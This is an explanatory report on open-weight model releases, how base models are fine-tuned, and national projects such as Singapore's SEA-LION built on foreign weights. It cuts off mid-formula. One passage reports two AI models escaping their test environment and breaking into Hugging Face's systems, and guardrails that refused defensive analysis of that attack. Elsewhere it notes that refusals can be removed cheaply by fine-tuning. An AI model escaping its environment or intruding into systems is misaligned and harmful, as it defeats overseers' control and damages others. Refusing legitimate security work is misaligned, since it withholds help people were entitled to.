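# Open-weight model releases and the demand from governments and firms for base models they can fine-tune

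## What open weights and base models are, and what a buyer gains by holding them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and train it further. Meta did much to popularise the practice with its Llama models in 2023, and other developers in the United States, China and Europe have since followed. Governments and firms that want control over the AI they depend on are among the most eager users, and many of them plan to retrain the models they download, for example to handle a national language or a bank's paperwork. How much they can adapt a model depends on exactly what the developer has released and on how models learn.

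### Weights, pretraining and base models

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this mostly by multiplying numbers that represent the text by other numbers, called weights, which are arranged in large tables called weight matrices. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026) compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts until the predictions are right. Engineers also call the weights parameters and describe a model's size by how many it has.

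Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining. The developer starts with random weights, runs the model over a very large body of text and, after each batch, changes every weight slightly to make the correct next token more likely. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the American AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the leading models now have more than a trillion parameters and have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens. This stage produces a base model in the strict sense, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because the training text includes documents such as exam papers, where one question follows another.

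To make a model people can talk to, the developer trains the base model further on examples of requests and good replies, and usually also rewards it for better replies. The resulting instruction-tuned model follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses some requests. Some developers publish both versions. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, for example, lists both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only the instruction-tuned versions of Google's own Gemma models.

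Policy papers and sales documents use "base model" more loosely, for any model that somebody adapts. For example, the form for tuning Gemini, Google's closed model, has a "Base model" field where the customer enters a finished commercial product. So a ministry that asks for a base model may want the raw result of pretraining, or may only want a model to build on. Engineers avoid the confusion by saying "base checkpoint", where a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

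### From closed service to open source

*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a Brookings commentary, places model releases on a range from closed to open-source. Developers of closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, keep the weights private, and customers send requests to the developer's machines through an app or an API, an interface for other software. Developers of open-source models publish the weights, the training data and the code that turned the data into weights. Open-weight models fall in between, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or code.

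Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code, both of which are needed to reproduce the model from scratch. This may not matter much to a buyer who only wants to run and retrain the model, but it matters a good deal to one who has to show a regulator what data the model was trained on.

A licence governs what the recipient may lawfully do with a model. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, alter, redistribute and sell the model if they do little more than keep the legal notices attached. Apache 2.0's copyright permission is also irrevocable, so a developer can change the terms only for later models. Restricted licences may rule out certain uses or require very large companies to negotiate separately. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms do much to prevent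 misuse, and cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence expressly prohibited it. The terms still limit buyers who respect them, so a defence ministry with careful lawyers will pass over a model whose licence excludes military work.

### How a buyer adapts a model

Adaptation can involve up to three stages, and a buyer may need only one. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in its original training, but on new plain text, perhaps several billion words of Thai or a library of case law. It can give a model a language or a body of knowledge that it largely lacks. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with the replies the trainers want, and it teaches form and behaviour more than facts. It needs little data, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.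 When good replies are scarce, trainers can have a stronger model write them, which is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the trainers supply tasks without example replies. The model makes several attempts at each task, a program or a person scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits work with checkable results, such as mathematics or code.

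A rule of thumb gives the computing bill for training. It takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six are the multiplication and the addition that each weight contributes as text passes forward through the model. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how the error depends on the model's intermediate results (two operations) and on the weights themselves (two more). For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N counts the parameters in use.

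Pretraining a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a fair figure for a good data-centre processor, would need 38 years, so developers use thousands at once. Continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens would take the same chip 69 days, and supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take it 20 minutes. (Reinforcement learning takes more computation than the formula suggests, since the model must also generate the attempts it learns from.) A buyer who starts from published weights skips the original pretraining and needs computation only for the further training.

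Computing time is only part of the expense, though. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the training software must hold several further numbers in memory for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this that has become the standard economy measure. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

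W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, α is a fixed scaling constant, and r, the rank, is a small number that the trainer picks. Only A and B change in training.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many, with 16 × 4,096 in A and the same number in B. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every entry of W. The entries can't change independently, though, because the whole change must be a sum of sixteen patterns, each the product of one column and one row. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, the trainer can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

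On GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 adapters on only two of the matrices in each layer, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. The saving in computation is smaller. The frozen weights need no gradients, so training skips two of the six operations. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its training software, gives a consistent figure of about 67 per cent of the compute.

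Thinking Machines Lab compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate search for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, models learned equally well with either method, provided the adapters covered all the layers and not just the attention matrices that Hu and colleagues had used. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information a score carries. If each attempt is worth one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. The adapters fell behind full fine-tuning when the data exceeded their capacity, and in some settings large batches reduced their performance more than that of full fine-tuning.

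Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service built on LoRA, so its favourable claims deserve a little less weight, but the limits it reports run against its own interest and agree with earlier work. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the weight matrices themselves and found that the two methods leave them with very different structures, a difference the lab's measurements would not have caught. Models that score equally on the target task may therefore behave differently on others. An adapter will probably serve a firm that wants its reports in house style. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a project of about that kind, which used rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 13B in every phase of training. Adapters fall short for a national project with tens of billions of tokens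 in a neglected language, so it has more reason to pay for full training.

The buyer has to choose a starting checkpoint before training an adapter, because an adapter modifies one particular set of weights and is of little use on any other. The base checkpoint suits buyers who have a lot of material and want to decide for themselves how the model responds. Continued pretraining normally starts there, because long training on plain text erodes conversational habits, and supervised fine-tuning then adds new ones. Researchers who want to see what a training method adds also prefer base checkpoints, and Thinking Machines Lab used them for its reinforcement learning experiments. A buyer who has only a few hundred examples and doesn't want to teach a model how to converse does better with the instruction-tuned version, which comes with the developer's refusals and tone.

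### Fine-tuning without the weights

Providers of closed models also sell fine-tuning. A Gemini customer uploads a file of examples and can set the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate. The customer then receives an endpoint, an address on Google's machines for sending requests to the tuned model. The customer cannot move the tuned model elsewhere, inspect it, or keep it running after the provider retires the model it was tuned from.

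Access to fine-tuning through a vendor can be short-lived, as OpenAI has shown. On 7 May 2026 it closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI withdraws the models they were built on. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, yet it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later, which will also end the fine-tuned versions.

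A buyer can fine-tune an open-weight model on rented processors and still keep the resulting weights. Google Cloud will tune Llama, Qwen or Gemma for a customer and put the finished weights in the customer's storage, and the customer can then run them anywhere. Thinking Machines Lab does the same with Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are files, so once a developer publishes them, others can copy, store and share them indefinitely. Deleting the original page doesn't remove those copies, and Özcan and colleagues describe release as impossible to undo.

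The safeguards inside the files are no more secure. Instruction tuning trains a model to refuse requests in the same way it trains it to be polite, with examples and rewards that shift the weights, and no separate mechanism enforces the refusals. Someone who holds the weights can shift them again with examples in which the model complies, and judging by the arithmetic above, a small run of that sort is cheap. A closed provider adds other defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs and accounts that it can suspend, but anyone who downloads a model can leave those out. A base checkpoint has had little training in refusal to begin with.

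Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users also weakened a model's safety training by accident, through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A hospital or ministry that retrains a model therefore takes on a duty to test it again. Developers have begun to test for a release's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what a wrongdoer could already do.

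### What buyers want, and what it costs them

Many buyers want open weights because no one else can switch off a model that runs in their own building, the same permanence that troubles safety researchers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular programming tool, because SpaceX had bought the company. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the cut-off date and said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Developers who used those models in Cursor had eleven weeks to rearrange their work. Governments fear a similar loss of access on a larger scale. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawn from research and a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model,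 the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch".

Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds growing unease, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not send its records to anyone else. It loses most of that advantage if it runs the model on an American company's cloud.

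A buyer who holds the weights can also change the model and decide what it may work on. Brookings recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Hugging Face's staff first used Claude models to analyse the attack, but the guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated taking an exploit apart like launching one. The staff got further with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Holding the weights also lets a buyer test a version that will not change unexpectedly, and study its internal workings. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, warns that organisations may not know what is in a model of uncertain origin, or whether it could "phone home" with their data. The weights themselves cannot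 open a network connection, but code supplied with them might, and a careful installer can guard against that. It is harder to learn what went into the model, even by studying it, because nobody can read a training set off the weights.

Language matters most to governments. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) note that foreign models often do worse in local languages and settings, but most countries can't train a frontier model themselves. The obvious middle course is to adapt another country's open weights, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that adapting American ones is still the dominant approach.

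Cost is a weaker argument for open models than its advocates claim. Brookings says open models can be much cheaper in the long run than continual payments to a closed provider, but it gives no figures. The savings must depend on demand, because hardware costs the same whether or not it is in use. Owning it saves money under heavy, steady demand but wastes money for an office that needs a few hundred answers a day. The case for running a model locally is stronger where delay matters, as in a search and rescue drone that cannot wait for a distant server.

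Bargaining power is harder to observe. The Stanford FSI memo treats domestic capacity, which may include modified foreign open models, as a fallback if a country loses access to foreign models. It expects countries to use other sources of leverage to deter a cut-off, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data. Still, a firm that has a workable open model as a backup can presumably push for better terms when it renews its API contract.

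Holding the weights also brings burdens, starting with hardware. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes before compression and need a room of specialised machines. The chips come mostly from Nvidia, and some countries need American export approval to get them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer for this reason. Open weights make a country less dependent on model developers but leave it about as dependent on chipmakers and cloud companies.

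Skilled staff are even scarcer in many places, and the Stanford FSI memo describes national projects announced without clear funding or the expertise to carry them out. After installation, someone still has to secure the system, test it after each change, and repeat the fine-tuning when a better model appears, because the old adapter will not work with the new one.

The best model is usually one that the buyer cannot download. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 generally outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on its developer's own benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5. A lag of some months hardly matters for translating forms or sorting correspondence, but it might matter a great deal for defending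 a power grid against attackers who use the newest models. According to the Stanford FSI memo, national plans may depend on which work needs a frontier model and which needs only a "good enough" one, and many governments have yet to decide this.

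## Singapore, Ukraine and the national models built on foreign weights

A government that wants a model fluent in its own language can adapt another country's weights for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, and many now do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a count of these efforts. Singapore's SEA-LION model family is one of them, and its developers have documented their work on American, Chinese and Swiss weights in unusual detail.

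### What CNAS counts as a sovereign model

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project as sovereign AI if it has material government support, an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, and a real investment in computing, models or data. Model and data projects need at least $250,000 of public money, and infrastructure projects need at least $2 million. Where a government has published no budget, CNAS judges by the project's scale. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to a commercial model, such as a ministry's ChatGPT subscription. It therefore can't show whether governments prefer open weights to closed services.

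By June 2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classifies 59 per cent of them as infrastructure, 32 per cent as models and 9 per cent as data. Of about 63 model projects, 25 have a disclosed base model, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), three-fifths of the foreign bases are American, and the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma family tie for second place behind Llama. Alibaba's Qwen comes next. Another 21 projects train from scratch, which leaves at least about 17 whose origins are undisclosed.

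The denominators change from one publication to the next. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), by Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index, uses the January 2026 data, which covered 139 projects, including 50 model projects. In that data 23 projects built on a disclosed base, and because some used several, they named 36 bases in total. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, or 39 per cent. In June it was in 14 of 25 projects, or 56 per cent, but the apparent rise comes entirely from counting projects instead of uses. Llama's count stayed at 14 while the number of model projects grew by about 13. The share of models trained from scratch also varies between publications. Twenty-one of 63 is a third, but CNAS's August commentary puts such models at about 40 per cent of all model projects.

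AI Singapore, the national programme that builds SEA-LION, did not release a Qwen-based version until late 2025. Chavez nevertheless counts SEA-LION, which began in 2023, as the one sovereign project that used Qwen before 2025. CNAS seems to date a base model by the project's launch, which puts Qwen's arrival in Singapore about two years early. With the later date, Chinese base models appear to have spread more abruptly. By mid-2026 CNAS had found Qwen in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and Kazakhstan had built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

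In the January data, 43 of the 50 publicly funded model projects had released their weights or planned to. Of these, 26 used permissive licences, 11 imposed restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and six had yet to release their weights. Chavez lists three projects as clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, and could not determine the status of the other four. Publicly funded projects therefore add to the stock of open models as well as drawing on it, though the number of projects does not measure how many people use the results.

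### SEA-LION's changing foundations

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is one of two national language models in a government programme worth 70 million Singapore dollars. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) said that it does not compete at the frontier and described it as a base model grounded in the region. He used "base model" loosely, to mean something others can build on.

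AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch and has started from other developers' weights ever since.

| SEA-LION version | Starting weights | Main adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Trained from scratch |
| v2 | Llama 3 8B | Continued pretraining |
| v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Gemma 2 9B | Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens each, then instruction tuning |
| v4 (2025) | Gemma 3 27B; Qwen3-32B; several smaller models | About 500 billion added tokens for Gemma, about 100 billion for Qwen |
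| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B; Gemma 4 E2B | Distillation from stronger models |
| v4.8 (September 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B; Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Continued pretraining on 150 billion and 33.5 billion tokens, then distillation |

The third version has the most clearly documented method. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first ran small trials, each on 10 billion tokens, to find the right mixture of text. They settled on 55 per cent regional languages (among which they count Chinese), 25 per cent English and 20 per cent code. They included English to keep the model from losing what it had already learned. They then trained each model on 200 billion tokens using eight rented Amazon machines, which took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma. By the six-operations rule, the Llama run needed a fiftieth of the computation required to pretrain the same model on 10 trillion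 tokens.

The team began from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, and the continued pretraining weakened its ability to follow instructions. To restore it, they trained both models on 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, about five million of which were written by Gemma and Qwen models. They also merged models by combining the weights of several that shared an ancestor. These merges included Meta's and Google's own instruction-tuned releases. The finished Llama version therefore drew on models from three foreign developers.

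Ng and colleagues report large gains on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. The Llama version averaged 61.84, compared with 41.48 for Meta's instruction-tuned original, and the Gemma version averaged 69.35, compared with 55.33. Gemma's gain does not fit the detailed results. Its largest improvement on any of the accompanying language and instruction-following scores was 10.5 points, so no weighted average of them could rise by 14. Either the reported average covers tests that the table omits, or one of the figures is wrong. A plain mean of the seven scores rises from 67.3 to 72.9 for Gemma and from 54.1 to 66.9 for Llama. Adaptation still helped, and English results also improved slightly, but the benefit for a good multilingual base looks closer to six points than fourteen.

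At an earlier stage of the same models, continued pretraining alone had added 6.05 points to the Llama base model's average and 7.19 to Gemma's. Much of the remaining gain appears to have come from instruction tuning and merging, which need far less text.

### Tokenisation and the choice of a base

Ng and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it did best on multilingual tests, and they credit part of its later success to its large vocabulary. The vocabulary is the set of tokens that the tokeniser can cut text into before the model processes it. Developers build it by finding sequences of characters that recur in a sample of text. A common English word usually gets its own token, but a script that is rare in the sample gets few tokens, so the tokeniser has to cut its words into single characters or even bytes. Tamil, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese characters take three bytes each in the standard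 encoding, so in the worst case one letter becomes three tokens.

If a language needs five times as many tokens as it would with a better tokeniser, generating a reply takes five times as many steps, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text as 25,600 would otherwise. A billion tokens of Khmer training data would likewise contain only a fifth as much text.

Replacing the tokeniser is awkward because a model's first and last weight matrices have an entry for each token in the vocabulary, so every new token needs untrained weights. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of the work on v4, describes two remedies, which are adding tokens to the existing vocabulary or building a new tokeniser, and the second requires a complete pretraining run. A developer who finds a base model with a suitable tokeniser avoids both. AI Singapore tested Gemma 3's tokeniser on regional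 text and decided that it needed no changes. The team also wanted Gemma 3's image processing, long context window and ability to call other software, and it could afford to train a model with 27 billion parameters.

Late in 2025 AI Singapore released another v4 model, built on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* credits the model's byte-pair tokeniser, which builds tokens by repeatedly joining symbols that often appear side by side, with better handling of scripts such as Thai and Burmese. The model could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which was useful in a region where many small firms have no access to large processors.

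AI Singapore stopped using Llama for new versions of SEA-LION after v3.5, but it moved to several suppliers, not just Alibaba. Its *SEA-LION v4* collection offers models from Google, Alibaba and the Swiss Apertus project, and AI Singapore had already used Google's Gemma alongside Llama in v3. TechNode's headline, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), is therefore misleading, and it is typical of press coverage that presented the change as a defection.

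Accounts differ on how much of the Qwen work Singapore did itself. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper by researchers building another Southeast Asian model, classes the extra 100 billion tokens as continued pretraining. Computer Weekly describes them as post-training by AI Singapore, but AI Singapore's project page lists the model as supervised fine-tuning. TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the training, while AI Singapore contributed data and ran the evaluation. If so, Singapore depended on Alibaba for some of the adaptation as well as for the weights.

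In May 2026 the project adopted a cheaper training method. For AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team skipped continued pretraining, kept Qwen's tokeniser and trained the model to imitate a stronger one. A companion model was built on the small Gemma 4 E2B, according to SEA-LION researcher Montalan (2026).

### Nemotron and the limits of adding text

The September 2026 release is the best test of how far adaptation can make up for a poor fit. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report, describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. One has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, and the other has 120 billion and uses 12 billion. Nvidia had published base checkpoints for both sizes, and this time AI Singapore started from those.

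AI Singapore also kept Nvidia's tokeniser, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. Tokenisation had been part of Gemma's appeal, but it plainly did not decide this choice. Nvidia's involvement may have mattered more. AI Singapore lists the models as joint work with Nvidia and trained them with Nvidia's software.

The team emphasised questions and answers, worked reasoning, code and translated sentence pairs over ordinary web pages. Continued pretraining on 32 Nvidia H200 chips took 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger, or about 3,600 and 6,000 chip-hours. At $10 per chip-hour, a high estimate, the two runs together would have cost less than $100,000, excluding staff, data preparation and failed experiments.

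Next came a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers. At each position in an answer, the training software compares the probabilities that the student and a stronger teacher give to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student to reduce

Σ p_student(x) × log [p_student(x) / p_teacher(x)],

where the sum runs over the teacher's most likely tokens. The measure is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. Because the student wrote the answers, it gets corrected on mistakes it actually makes. The teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra, another Nvidia model, with 550 billion parameters. Finally, the team merged the results with Nvidia's own instruction-tuned models.

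SEA-HELM now covers seven languages. The scores for the larger model, before and after adaptation, were as follows.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 26.37 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 34.52 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 15.05 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 12.05 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 4.59 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 4.09 |
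| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 2.32 |
| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 | 14.14 |

Tamil and Burmese improved the most but still scored lowest. *SEA-LION-v4.8* attributes their low scores partly to the tokeniser and warns that more text may bring diminishing returns where the tokeniser's vocabulary is poor. Filipino gained four points although the continued pretraining had no dedicated Filipino text, so some of the improvement must have carried over from other languages or come from later training. The unadapted model was already nearly as good as the adapted one in Indonesian, which has far more speakers than the others. A government whose language the big developers already serve well gets little extra fluency from such a project and would need another reason to pay for it.

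The smaller model did less well, rising from 46.89 to 51.57. (The starting score of 46.06 in the report's abstract belongs to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a later Nvidia model that the team merged in at the end.) The smaller model's Thai score fell from 62.90 to 62.60, although the report states that all seven languages improved. Both models scored lower on some of the safety tests, which check whether a model can recognise inappropriate requests and replies. The larger one fell from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian and from 45.18 to 41.89 in Filipino, but rose from zero to 65.55 in Tamil.

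AI Singapore designed both the models and the SEA-HELM tests, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. Still, native speakers helped write the tests, and each score averages eight runs. A more serious problem is that the published comparison does not separate the effect of the added text from that of the teacher model. A country planning its own project would want to know which of the two to pay for.

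### Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates

Ukraine has made a similar choice and explains it in more political terms. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, wrote in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's policy paper *Open Source* (February 2026) that the government was already fine-tuning a national model and had chosen Gemma because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine is also assembling datasets from court documents, teaching materials and wartime archives. One obvious use for a national model is in Diia, the state app through which more than 23 million people get documents and services.

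Bornyakov's argument is about who controls the parts around the model, and he offers no test scores or comparison with other base models. He says that a state needs to be able to inspect AI used in defence, health care and government. Gemma only partly meets that need, because Google has not published its training data. His argument appears in a paper in which the Tony Blair Institute argues that national models trained from scratch are often a poor use of public money.

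Singapore's record supports the idea that the adaptation layer lasts longer than the base model. AI Singapore has repeatedly replaced its starting weights while keeping its tests, its instruction data and much of its staff. Ukraine could do the same if its datasets and tests are good enough to reuse with later models.

Some countries build on foreign weights even though they could afford to train their own base models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, by CNAS's count. Yet K2 Think, the reasoning model that the Emirati university MBZUAI and the technology group G42 released in September 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Chavez calls it a flagship sovereign model and notes that it appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American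 partners. The country was relying on the United States for computing and on China for weights. A reasoning model gets much of its skill from training after pretraining, so its builders may have seen little point in repeating the pretraining when Alibaba's weights were freely available.

### What a government controls, and what it still depends on

According to CNAS, sovereignty at the model layer means, for most of these governments, being able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's API or licensing terms. Open weights largely provide the first part. If relations between Google and Ukraine broke down, Ukraine could keep running and modifying its copies of Gemma.

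A country can keep its present model indefinitely, but it can't make the original developer publish a successor, and Meta and Alibaba now withhold their strongest models. This matters a good deal for the national projects, because Llama is their most common base. Singapore is the best protected because it has already switched base models, but it must still accept the next supplier's tokeniser and language coverage.

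The base model's licence can also limit how freely a national model is shared, because a ministry cannot pass on more rights than it received. Ng and colleagues promised to release both v3 models under the permissive MIT licence. The later Llama-based v3.5 carries Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, according to its page on Ollama, a site that distributes models for local use. That licence requires very large companies to seek separate permission and anyone who distributes a derived model to begin its name with "Llama".

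Undisclosed training data also makes models harder to adapt. When AI Singapore worked on Gemma 3, its experiments suggested that the model had probably already been trained on most of the good public text in widely used languages. Google DeepMind reports that new material in Indonesian helped more than repeating old material. Without a list of Google's sources, the team had to infer what the model had been trained on from its own training runs. It is also hard to tell whether undisclosed data included the questions later used to test a model.

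Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and the v4.8 models were trained on its chips. The Tony Blair Institute calls it "vertical lock-in" when an open model draws a country into the cloud service, software and chips around it. SEA-LION shows how that might start. The Gemma 3 version was trained on Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud supported the Qwen version, and the Nemotron versions were trained with Nvidia's software. AI Singapore moved from one supplier to the next, so it is not locked in yet, but a country with fewer engineers might well stay with whichever supplier helped it first.

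### Whether these users changed the models

Singapore, Ukraine and the Emirates chose among models that developers had already released. There is little evidence that they influenced those releases by asking a developer to add a language, change a tokeniser, loosen a licence or publish a base checkpoint.

The most promising evidence that Singapore influenced Qwen's general release comes from Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. It says the Qwen team raised the share of translation and cross-lingual tasks in post-training, which helped with informal chat and with the mixtures of English and local languages common in Southeast Asia. This may describe work done specifically for Singapore's version, or it may describe how Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 for everyone. Either way, Alibaba does not credit Singapore with a change to its general release.

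In October 2025 an anonymous visitor to Nvidia's Nemotron ideas portal asked for Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese support, citing the needs of sovereign model builders (*multi-lingual support for more South East Asian languages*, 2025). Nemotron 3, released later, handles all three languages tolerably well, but one anonymous request doesn't show why. The tokeniser's treatment of Khmer, Lao and Tamil is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that Nvidia designed the family with Southeast Asia in mind.

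Developers have been more willing to adjust their services. Google's engineers tuned their training software for AI Singapore's work on Gemma 3 and nearly doubled the speed of each training step. Such help costs Google little because it also rents out the computers, and it makes the next contract more likely. This suggests that national projects have some commercial influence, especially as showcases, but it does not show that they change what a developer puts in the weights.

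Governments have had a more visible effect by releasing their own open models. AI Singapore publishes its v4.8 base checkpoints along with the finished models so that others can do their own instruction tuning. One of its v4 models is a fine-tuned version of Apertus, another public project, which Switzerland trained from scratch.

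## Switzerland and South Korea train their own base models

A growing number of governments pay to train a national model from scratch, although they could adapt a foreign one for a fraction of the cost, as Singapore does. CNAS counted 21 from-scratch projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. They make up a larger share of national model projects than ever before, and about two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Switzerland's Apertus and South Korea's A.X K1 are larger than most of these, and their developers have published technical reports that describe what such a project involves.

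CNAS attributes the growth to governments' fear of losing access to foreign providers. A ministry that already holds open weights has less reason to fear this, but it might doubt that the developer will release a successor, or want to know what text the model was trained on. It might also want the country to have engineers who have trained a large model. The Swiss developers stressed lawful data and coverage of neglected languages, while South Korea wanted a domestic industry that could compete with American and Chinese developers.

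### Apertus and its training data

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus models in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English.

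Most of the text came from web pages that others had collected between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, and many have recently added instructions aimed at AI companies. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when the crawler visited. The Swiss team instead applied the January 2025 versions to the whole collection, so a newspaper that opted out in 2024 also had its 2015 articles removed. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens.

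The robots.txt filter on Apertus's training data has gaps. The team checked only the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and it treated pages as usable when it could not retrieve a robots.txt file. Apertus was therefore trained on material whose owners had not objected, a weaker standard than requiring their consent.

### A training objective that limits memorised text

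A model that has seen a passage many times may reproduce it word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose personal details. To reduce this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a variant of the usual objective called the Goldfish loss:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

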